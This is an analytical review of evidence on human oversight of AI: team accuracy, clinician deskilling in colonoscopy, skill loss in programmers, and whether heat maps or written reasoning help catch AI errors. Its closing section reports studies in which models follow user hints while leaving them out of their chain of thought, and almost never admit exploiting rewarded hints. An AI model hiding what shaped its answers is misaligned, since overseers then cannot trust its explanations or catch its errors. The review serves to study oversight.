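A physician with a model can do better than a physician alone and still do worse than the model alone. The largest synthesis of experiments on this, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, covers generative AI in all fields. AI agents searched the literature and extracted 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but they did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52).

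Only 171 of the comparisons included a test of the AI alone, so the second result rests on much less data. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, which they regard as a sanity check. Results also varied greatly between experiments, and an average across essays, software and diagnosis is a poor guide to any one hospital. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a health care meta-analysis of 52 studies, in which Liu and colleagues found that teams beat both the clinician and the AI less often than expected.

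*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) helps to explain the shortfall. It combines the results of 106 experiments, mostly on older kinds of AI, and a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. People and AI together outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI at the task, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was better.

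Two tasks from the same study show how this can happen. The AI was right 73% of the time in both.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

With the birds, people corrected enough of the AI's mistakes to cut its error rate from 27% to 10%. With the reviews, they made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right, which raised the error rate by four percentage points. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at deciding when to trust the AI. The study did not test that explanation. Overlap in errors might also contribute, since people and the AI may have found different birds difficult but struggled with the same reviews.

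If this hypothesis is right, physicians reviewing a model that diagnoses better than they do are in the same position as the people reading hotel reviews. They would still do better with the model than without it, which is why trials that compare only those two conditions can look encouraging.

The shortfall does not appear in every task. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, physicians revised AI drafts of explanations about end-of-life care. Thirty healthcare professionals rated the revised texts as more medically valid than texts written by physicians alone or by the AI alone. A physician can revise a draft sentence by sentence and keep the good parts, but usually has to either accept a diagnosis or replace it. The raters were also judging quality, and their ratings could not be checked against a later test result.

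### Whether too much trust and too little have the same cause

Suppose a physician cannot tell good advice from bad at all and accepts 80% of a model's recommendations. That physician will accept 80% of the bad advice, which looks like over-reliance, and reject 20% of the good advice, which looks like under-reliance.

The best evidence for a shared cause comes from studies that record both mistakes in the same people. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people were only slightly more likely to keep their first answer when it was right than when it was wrong. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), medical students gained most from AI when their own diagnoses were weakest, but they did not seem to reliably tell its helpful influence from its harmful influence.

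The physicians in Qazi's study did better than this. Those given error-free advice failed to rank the correct diagnosis first in 9.5% of cases. If physicians had followed flawed advice just as readily, they would have been right in at most about 10% of the flawed cases, but by the estimate above they were right in 62%. They could evidently tell some bad advice from good. The 62% may overstate this ability, however, because some physicians did not read the advice and the planted errors may not always have concerned the leading diagnosis.

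Even with this ability, physicians may introduce more errors than they correct when the model is accurate enough. If we treat 62% as the catch rate and 9.5% as the false override rate, the break-even formula implies that their review would reduce errors only if the model were wrong more than about 13% of the time.

A limited ability to judge advice probably explains much of both problems, but not every failure to benefit from a model. A physician who asks a poor question and gets a poor answer has not misjudged good advice. Goh's trial is therefore much weaker evidence for a shared cause than the gap between 76% and 92% suggests.

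Medical knowledge seems to help physicians judge advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, used an AI tool that explained its diagnoses of skin conditions. Wrong explanations had much less influence on people with more clinical training, but still had some. Qazi says that the physicians in the 58-person trial outperformed the AI in 31% of cases, and that these cases involved warning signs and context that it seemed to have missed. Physicians have to recognise such details without being told that they matter, which takes the same knowledge as diagnosing the patient unaided.

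## Whether clinicians lose skill after working with AI

If judging an AI's advice takes much the same knowledge as doing the task alone, an overseer who gets worse at the task will probably also get worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Greengrass (2026) distinguishes three ways AI could leave clinicians less skilled in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*. Deskilling is losing an ability the clinician already had. Never-skilling is failing to develop an ability because the AI does the work that would have taught it. Mis-skilling is absorbing the AI's errors and carrying them into later reasoning.

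Studies that compare the same doctors before and after they start using AI can detect deskilling but not never-skilling, because a trainee who has always worked with AI has no earlier performance to compare with. There is hardly any direct evidence of mis-skilling. The closest is the experiment by Vinas and colleagues, in which physicians rated a drug as more effective for patients with a meaningless AI label. The researchers did not test how those physicians would treat patients without labels.

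Even deskilling has been studied very little in medicine. Sánchez found direct evidence of it in only one study, which concerned colonoscopy.

### A fall in detection at four Polish centres

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining while slowly withdrawing it. The main aim is to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma or cancer. Patients whose endoscopist has a higher rate are less likely to develop bowel cancer later, so hospitals use the rate to measure quality. The rate also depends on how many of the patients have adenomas.

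AI systems for colonoscopy draw a box around suspected growths on the live video. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which the detection rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without it.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies that the same doctors performed without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial, and from then on the system switched on or off automatically according to the date. The researchers excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre after the change, while the doctors were getting used to the system. The 19 endoscopists had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and each had performed more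 than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before the AI was introduced, the endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 unaided colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 unaided colonoscopies (22.4%), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for factors including the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (0.53 to 0.89).

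The missing adenomas seem to have been mostly the less dangerous ones. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, was 0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after. But advanced adenomas are rare enough that the study could have missed a large change, and the endoscopists found only 14 cancers across both periods.

### Other explanations for the fall

The study had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI, so anything else that changed between autumn and winter could have contributed. The later patients included more men, who have more adenomas, but they were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. The researchers could not adjust for factors they had not recorded, including the reason for the colonoscopy in more than a third of patients.

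Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, a large change unrelated to AI. The centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those done with AI. The doctors may not have been busier overall, since these patients partly replaced people coming for screening. But patients from a waiting list could easily have differed from earlier ones.

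The fall was also uneven. Detection fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, so the women account for roughly two-thirds of the total fall. Detection also fell furthest at the two centres where it had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain the larger falls at those two centres, but detection should then have improved at the weaker centres, and it fell at all four.

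In the second period, endoscopists found an adenoma in 186 of the 734 colonoscopies they performed with AI, or 25.3%. If AI had raised detection by about a fifth, as it did in the trials, and nothing else had changed, the rate would have been about 34%. Instead, it was lower than the doctors' rate without AI a few months earlier, although this difference was not statistically significant.

A general decline in detection would produce this pattern even if nobody lost any skill. If different patients or working conditions lowered detection by about a quarter, with or without AI, the unaided rate would drop from 28.4% to about 21%, and the usual benefit of AI would bring the assisted rate to about 25%. Both are close to what the researchers found.

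Deskilling could also produce this result. If the endoscopists had become less thorough, they might have found fewer adenomas on their own and recovered only part of the loss when the AI was on. The centres would then have been worse off than before they bought the system. Budzyń and colleagues add that the trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because their control groups could have included doctors whose unaided performance had already declined. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without knowing whether the control-group doctors in each trial had been using AI on other patients.

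The data are not enough to tell the two accounts apart. The gap between assisted and unaided colonoscopies in the second period was only 2.9 points, with a confidence interval from about −2 to 7. Data from similar centres that did not use AI over the same winter would have been much more informative.

### Lost ability or less effort

The endoscopist Omer Ahmad calls the study "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling" in a commentary quoted in The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*. Even if the AI caused the fall in detection, "deskilling" may be the wrong word, because doctors would also detect fewer adenomas if they searched less carefully or had a higher threshold for suspicion. Doctors with decades of practice seem unlikely to forget within three months what an adenoma looks like, especially when they still worked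 without AI on many days.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. The best simple check would have been withdrawal time, which is how long an endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel on the way out, but the researchers did not have that data. A missed adenoma is equally bad for the patient whatever the cause, but the cause matters a great deal to a hospital because doctors can presumably regain effort much faster than lost knowledge.

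van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title as the study, prefer to speak of "skill reallocation". An endoscopist who expects the AI to spot growths may spend less attention on watching each frame and more on making sure that the camera sees the whole lining. They argue that this is harmless as long as doctors keep the abilities they need when the AI is absent or wrong. It is a reasonable idea, but the Polish data do not show that the doctors got better at anything in exchange. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their own work as hypothesis-generating and call for better trials.

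### Two studies that found no decline

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) followed endoscopists at a single Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. The researchers then matched patients with similar recorded characteristics, leaving 2,356 colonoscopies with AI and 2,356 without it. Fifty-three endoscopists took part, according to the journal's *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026).

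The researchers called endoscopists strong detectors if their detection rate before the AI was introduced was at least 25%, and weak detectors if it was lower. They tracked performance with a cumulative sum, a running total that shows whether results drift above or below the expected level. In procedures without AI, the strong detectors improved over the three years and the weak ones did not change significantly. Regression to the mean cannot explain this, because it would have pulled the strong detectors down and the weak ones up.

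However, doctors also improve with ordinary practice over three years. The study could not have shown whether the strong detectors would have improved even more without AI, because everyone at the centre used AI in some rooms. The matched sample also contains only about 44 unaided procedures per endoscopist over the three years.

The other study, from Norway, is *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). Its 13 endoscopists performed a total of 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Unlike adenomas, these polyps can be counted without a laboratory result. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after its removal (odds ratio 0.93, confidence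 interval 0.76 to 1.12). A lasting fall as large as the Polish estimate (odds ratio 0.69) would therefore be surprising, at least for these six doctors.

| Study | Endoscopists | Unaided procedures compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced, four centres | Before AI, and on AI-free days in the months after | Detection fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Okumura and colleagues | 53, no novices, one centre | Over three years of working in rooms with and without AI | Strong detectors improved, weak ones did not change |
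| Pedersen and colleagues | Six experienced and seven less experienced, three clinics | Before AI, and after its removal | No significant change |

Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after the AI had been removed, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. They suggest that any harm may be temporary. This would explain why the Norwegian and Polish results differ, but not the Japanese result, since doctors in Japan also alternated between working with and without AI. How much the doctors relied on the AI may be part of the explanation. It did not raise detection among the experienced Norwegian doctors even while they were using it, so they may have paid it little attention and never come to rely on it.

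### An exchange of letters about the Japanese study

Henry and East challenged the Japanese results in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (*Endoscopy*, February 2026). They noticed that doctors had found more large adenomas and more cancers in the group without AI. They suggested that the AI distracts endoscopists with trivial growths, and they overlook dangerous ones as a result. If so, the adenoma detection rate could stay high while patients became less safe.

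In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team confirmed that high-grade adenomas made up 4.6% without AI and 3.0% with it, and invasive cancers 1.8% and 0.7%. They argued that the numbers were small and that an endoscopist would hardly need AI to see such large lesions. The cancers averaged about 2 cm. They thought unrecorded differences between the patients were a more likely explanation. They also suggested that doctors might have learned from the AI and so done better when working without it.

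The percentages overstate the difference. The reply reports 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, but 31 out of 2,356 patients is 1.3%, not 1.8%. The percentages match the counts only if they are shares of all the lesions found. The AI group had more small lesions, which makes the dangerous ones a smaller share even if doctors found just as many. The counts are a fairer comparison because the groups were equal in size. Doctors found nearly as many high-grade adenomas with AI (72) as without it (79). The gap in cancers remains, and chance alone would produce one that large only about 3% of the time, but it is based on 47 cases.

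The dispute is about what doctors find while the AI is on, so it does not directly affect the evidence on deskilling. But it makes the Japanese study less reassuring. If patients in the two kinds of room differed in ways the matching missed, the trend in unaided detection could also partly reflect which patients were assigned to which room.

### Why a single doctor's decline is so hard to see

Detection rates are noisy because each colonoscopy yields only a yes or a no. The usual formula for the number of procedures needed in each period is

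*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true detection rates before and after. The number 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.377 / 0.0036, or about 820 unaided procedures in each period. Detecting a fall half as large would take about 3,400 in each period.

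The Polish endoscopists each performed an average of 42 unaided colonoscopies in the three months before AI was introduced. At that pace, one doctor would need almost five years to perform the first 820 and at least as long again to perform the second 820. With only three months of data from before AI and three months from after, a test of one average doctor would have about a 9% chance of detecting a real six-point fall.

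A doctor who had lost skill could even find their own figures reassuring. If all 19 endoscopists had truly lost six points, about a quarter of them would still have appeared to improve by chance, and in the study four did. Neither those four nor the doctors with the steepest falls can conclude much about their own skill, and Budzyń and colleagues warn against reading the individual results closely.

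Pooling procedures across doctors solves part of the problem. The Polish study as a whole had roughly the number of procedures that the formula requires, and the experienced Norwegian group had more. The less experienced Norwegian group had too few, partly because some of its members performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies after the AI was removed. The real requirement is higher, because the formula treats every procedure as independent, although procedures by the same doctor resemble each other. A hospital that leaves the AI on for every patient collects no unaided procedures, so it could never detect a decline.

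### Trainees who improved with AI

The most favourable evidence comes from people who are still learning. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three Polish endoscopists who had trained with AI to three who had not, over the first 1,000 colonoscopies each performed without AI after training. The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, against 30.3% for the others. They also found more sessile lesions, which are flat and easy to miss (12.5% against 7.1%), and seemed to spend about a minute longer on the inspection.

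These percentages are precise because they come from 6,000 patients, but the comparison includes only six doctors. The trainees were not randomly assigned, and new endoscopists vary widely. Even if the type of training made no difference, the three AI-trained doctors would take the top three places one time in 20. In Norway, the less experienced doctors found polyps in 31.9% of patients before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after its removal. The last figure is not good evidence of a lasting benefit, because the patients in that phase were older and the gain over the first phase disappeared after adjustment.

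Surgical trainees have also kept an advantage after AI guidance was removed. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, an experiment with robot-assisted stitching of kidney wounds, an AI showed trainees the path an expert's instruments would take. These trainees outperformed a control group on six measures in a final test without guidance.

Trainees could plausibly learn from this kind of help. When a box appears around a polyp, the trainee sees at once what they were about to miss, much as if a supervisor had pointed it out, and they still have to steer the camera and examine the growth. A system that gives a finished answer leaves the learner much less to do.

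### Programmers who learned less with AI

Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes a randomised trial that tested that second kind of help on 52 mostly junior software engineers. They all knew the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a library for programs that handle several tasks at once. Each had to build two features with Trio, and half could use an AI assistant that would write the correct code if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on the ideas they had just used.

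The engineers with AI scored 50% on average, and those without it scored 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that was not statistically significant. The largest gap was on questions about finding and explaining errors in code, the skill that someone reviewing an AI's code needs most. The engineers without AI ran into more errors during the task and had to fix them themselves, and the researchers think this is how they learned to find and explain errors.

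This is evidence of never-skilling, since nobody in the trial knew Trio beforehand. How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Those who let it write or repair their code averaged below 40% on the quiz, while those who asked it to explain things averaged 65% or more, close to the engineers without AI. But each pattern of use included just two to seven people, and the engineers chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or capable and would have scored well anyway. The engineers also took the quiz straight after the task, so the trial does not show whether the gap would last.

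### Giving up sooner once the AI is gone

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments, with 1,222 online participants in total, on tasks that most of them could already do. In each experiment, one group solved problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar and the other worked alone. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave both groups three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

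| Experiment | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but participants with AI could solve that many without knowing how to work with fractions, so more weak participants stayed in the AI group. The second experiment excluded people based on a test taken before the AI was available, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

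In each experiment, the difference in skip rates between the groups was about half the difference in solve rates, so giving up would explain only about half of the harm even if participants would have solved every extra problem they skipped. Some of the rest may be missed practice, because the control group had just worked through the earlier problems themselves. In the second experiment, participants who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. But participants had again chosen how to use the AI, so these groups may have differed in other ways.

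These people could not have forgotten fractions in a quarter of an hour, so the experiments support the idea that performance can drop soon after help disappears without any loss of knowledge. That is also the more plausible explanation for the fall in the Polish study, if AI caused it. Endoscopists have far more reason to persist than online volunteers with nothing at stake, so the effect is probably not the same size for them. Liu and colleagues also tested people immediately, so they do not know whether the effect lasts for hours, let alone months.

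Other experiments outside medicine have had mixed results on whether AI harms learning. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who could get cheap AI help with logic puzzles improved less than those with no AI, but the evidence was weak. By contrast, Contractor and Reyes found in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) that access to AI during a study session raised scores on a later test without AI by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and a smaller gain remained a week later. However, participants who had used AI were more likely to break the rules on the first test, which may have inflated the early result. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such experiments, reports that the gains went mainly to people who had asked for explanations, while those who had asked the AI to write text for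 them lost their advantage once they no longer had AI.

These experiments lasted minutes or days, while clinicians may work with AI for decades. The closest evidence over such a long period involves older software. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants who had relied on an automated system for more than ten years. When their firm took it away, they had forgotten how to do several routine parts of their job. Unlike the endoscopists, they had not done the work by hand every other day.

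## Whether explanations help people catch AI mistakes

An overseer who can see why an AI reached its answer might notice where it went wrong. Bainbridge wanted computers to use methods that an operator could follow, and an explanation seems to offer some of that benefit while letting the computer use a better method. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that FDA guidance calls on developers to make an AI's logic transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review it. Gaube and colleagues list explainability as a possible prerequisite for effective oversight.

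An explanation can help an overseer catch an AI's mistakes only if it reflects what the system actually did and the overseer understands it well enough to tell a good reason from a bad one. Checking the explanation also has to take less time and skill than doing the task again.

### Heat maps of a biased model

Malcom and Smith describe a randomised experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan that directly tested whether explanations help clinicians catch an AI's mistakes. In it, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states reviewed the symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays of real patients whose lungs had suddenly begun to fail. For each patient, they judged how likely the cause was to be pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

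Each clinician saw two cases without AI and six with an AI's predictions. For three of those six, the predictions came from a reasonably accurate model, and for the other three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. About half the clinicians also saw a heat map, which colours the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the prediction.

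Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. Adding the reported changes to that baseline gives these results:

| AI model | Accuracy with predictions only | Accuracy with predictions and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and the heat maps seemed to recover about 2.3 of them. The confidence interval for that recovery runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the heat maps may have had no benefit, or they may have recovered more than half of the loss. Even with a 7.2-point recovery, clinicians would have been less accurate than with no AI.

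The clinicians could have avoided the loss by ignoring the biased predictions, and the heat maps gave them a reason to do so. With the age-biased model, the maps highlighted irrelevant features such as the low bone density of patients over 80. But to recognise the bias, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, realise that bone density reveals age, and conclude that the model was treating age as a sign of pneumonia. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two-thirds of the participants did not know that an AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. Those participants would have had little reason to look for such a pattern, especially since an 85-year-old with failing lungs may well have pneumonia.

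A heat map also shows which part of an image a model relied on, but not how the model interpreted it. If the map highlights a shadow in the lung, the clinician still has to answer the original question of whether the shadow is pneumonia or fluid from a failing heart.

A clinician also cannot assume that the map is accurate. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* compared seven ways of making heat maps and found that all seven located disease significantly less well than human experts. The best method fell furthest behind the experts on small or irregularly shaped abnormalities. When a map highlights the wrong area, the model may have relied on the wrong part of the image, or the method may have misrepresented the model, and the clinician cannot tell which from the map alone.

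Heat maps do not seem to add much when the AI is good, either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. The AI's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heat maps raised it to only 88.5%, a gain that was not statistically significant.

### Explanations that make wrong answers more convincing

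Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, had already argued that the available explanation methods were unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients. They recommended testing models rigorously on both the developer's own data and data from elsewhere, and warned against requiring explainability for clinical use.

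Ghassemi has also argued that explanations can do harm. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an account of a talk Ghassemi gave in 2020, mentions an experiment in which people were less likely to catch a model's obvious errors when they could see the formula it used. Ghassemi still wants explanations for audits, where specialists look for flaws in a model as a whole. DeGrave's team audited COVID-19 models with heat maps, then edited the X-rays to test what the maps suggested. A clinician who has only a few minutes to assess one patient cannot carry out such an audit.

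The largest experiment on the persuasive effect comes from outside medicine. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. They chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that neither always following it nor always ignoring it would work best. Everyone who worked with the AI saw its answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was highlighted words or phrases. For the law questions, the researchers wrote a short argument for the AI's answer, even when it was wrong.

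On the beer reviews, the AI alone was right 84% of the time and people alone 82%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time. Explanations did not significantly change overall accuracy in any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. So the explanations mostly made people more willing to accept the AI's answers and did little to help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

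An explanation can be one-sided without containing anything false. In one review, the AI highlighted a positive opening sentence, and a worker who stopped reading there would have missed the negative ending. The confidence score was a better guide to where the mistakes were. The AI misjudged eight of the 50 reviews in each set, and seven of those eight were among the 25 it was least confident about. Bansal and colleagues showed people the case for both answers on those 25. People then agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

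On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, so workers saw it fail and learned to rely on it less. In a sample of workers' comments, 30% of those on this task said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% on the law questions. The workers also found out the right answer after every question, which clinicians rarely do.

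### When an explanation makes an answer cheap to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help with a decision only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. Its main example is an AI that says a maze has a way out and draws the path. A person can check the drawn path in seconds, even though finding one can take a long search. If the line crosses a wall, the person knows the explanation is wrong, although another way out may still exist.

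Fok and Weld compared 29 tasks from earlier studies, including two of Bansal's. In five, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, the pair did better than either alone only three times, and in those three it also did so without explanations. The difference is large, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, and five tasks is a small sample.

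If they are right, an explanation need not always reflect what the system did. A mathematician may guess a result and later write a proof, unrelated to how they guessed it, that still shows the result is true. Faithfulness matters more to someone who wants to predict how the system will handle the next case.

Even when verification reveals an error, the person still has to find the right answer. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that is right only 10% of the time but whose explanations always reveal whether it is right. A person who is 80% accurate alone would accept the AI's correct answers and solve the rest, for an overall accuracy of 10% + 90% × 80%, or 82%. A person who is 50% accurate alone would reach 55%. Both catch every mistake the AI makes, but how often they correct those mistakes depends on how accurate they are alone.

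Fok and Weld describe a maze task in which the AI has to say which of three exits is nearest. Drawing the path to one exit shows that the path exists, but not that the paths to the other two are longer. They predict that this explanation would not help much, whereas drawing the shortest path to each exit would. Diagnosis is usually more like this task than like finding a way out of a maze, because a diagnosis is also a claim about alternatives. A doctor who finds every sentence of an argument for one disease correct can still have most of the checking to do.

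One recent clinical experiment seems to contradict this. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found no significant gain from showing radiologists a standard answer or a list of diagnoses, but it did find one from showing them GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI (confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more often than those who saw the standard answer (0.3 to 14.2). The researchers concluded that the reasoning helped radiologists spot and correct the model's errors.

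The figures for wrong diagnoses do not support that conclusion. When GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning step by step, it got four of the 20 cases wrong, and radiologists followed it in 30% of their readings of those cases. With the standard answer it got five wrong, and radiologists followed it in about 28% of readings, calculated from the group sizes and percentages. The written reasoning was flawed in all four of the cases it got wrong, but radiologists who could read it rejected the diagnosis no more often than those who had only the standard answer.

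The benefit seems to have come mostly from correct diagnoses. Radiologists followed correct diagnoses 91% to 94% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 81% to 90% of the time with the standard answer. GPT-4 was also right on one more case in 20 when it reasoned step by step, which could account for up to 4.5 of the 7.2 points. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after adjusting for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, but the advantage was not significant in the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong. Persuading radiologists to accept good advice is useful, given how often they give an AI too little weight, but it does not make them better at catching mistakes.

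The list of diagnoses did worse. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis in 63% to 80% of readings. The researchers suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages people from thinking of a sixth. But the model failed on different cases in each format, so its wrong answers may have been more plausible in the list.

### What written reasoning can leave out

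Many current language models write out a chain of thought, a series of steps that leads to the answer. These steps can leave out some of what influenced the answer, even though they read like a record of how the model reached it. Training largely rewards a correct final answer, which a model can produce without writing down every influence.

Researchers test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning acknowledges this. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

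Young ran a similar test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The share of influenced answers in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with the highest rate coming from a newer DeepSeek model. Training method mattered more than model size. When the models followed the user's opinion, they acknowledged it only 53.9% of the time across all 12.

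Which text the overseer reads also matters. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Keyword searches are crude, and Young found in related work that three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. But the gap here is nearly 60 points, which suggests that an overseer who sees only the explanation in the final answer will miss most of these influences.

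Suppose a physician tells a model that they suspect pneumonia and asks for its opinion. The model also answers pneumonia, citing the fever, the cough and the shadow on the X-ray. If the physician's suspicion influenced that answer and the explanation leaves this out, the physician will think they have an independent second opinion. Rereading the explanation would not reveal the influence, because every finding in it may be real. Asking again without mentioning pneumonia would be a better check.

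The text can also contain errors that do not affect the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes models that make a mistake in a written step and then correct it without writing down the correction. An overseer who finds the mistake may reject a correct answer, which would raise the false override rate.

Written reasoning can still be useful despite these findings. A model can easily follow a hint without working through the problem, but *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) mentions evidence that reasoning tends to be more faithful when a model needs it to solve the problem. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that even an incomplete chain of thought can be informative for monitoring. An overseer should take it seriously when a model writes that it is guessing, but the absence of such a statement is much weaker evidence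 that the answer is sound.

Even an overseer who could detect unfaithful reasoning would not know which answers were wrong. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) measured unfaithfulness in two ways and found that neither was consistently linked to correctness. For example, a model that follows a correct hint without mentioning it gives the right answer with an unfaithful explanation.

When reasoning is long, people must also decide which steps to check. Du and colleagues measured how much each step mattered in solutions to maths problems by small Qwen3 models. They had the model continue 50 times from each point in a solution and counted how often it reached the same final answer. One solution contained two almost identical steps, each raising the possibility of a mistake. The first made no difference, but the second uncovered a wrong sign and raised the chance of reaching that final answer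 from about 52% to about 94%.

Du and colleagues then asked language models to pick out the important steps from the text. Capable models beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score possible given the noise in the measurements. A model trained for this task did fairly well on wrong solutions and poorly on correct ones. People might do better than these models, but there is little reason to expect it, since the physics annotators in Yeadon's pilot often disagreed about which step went wrong first.

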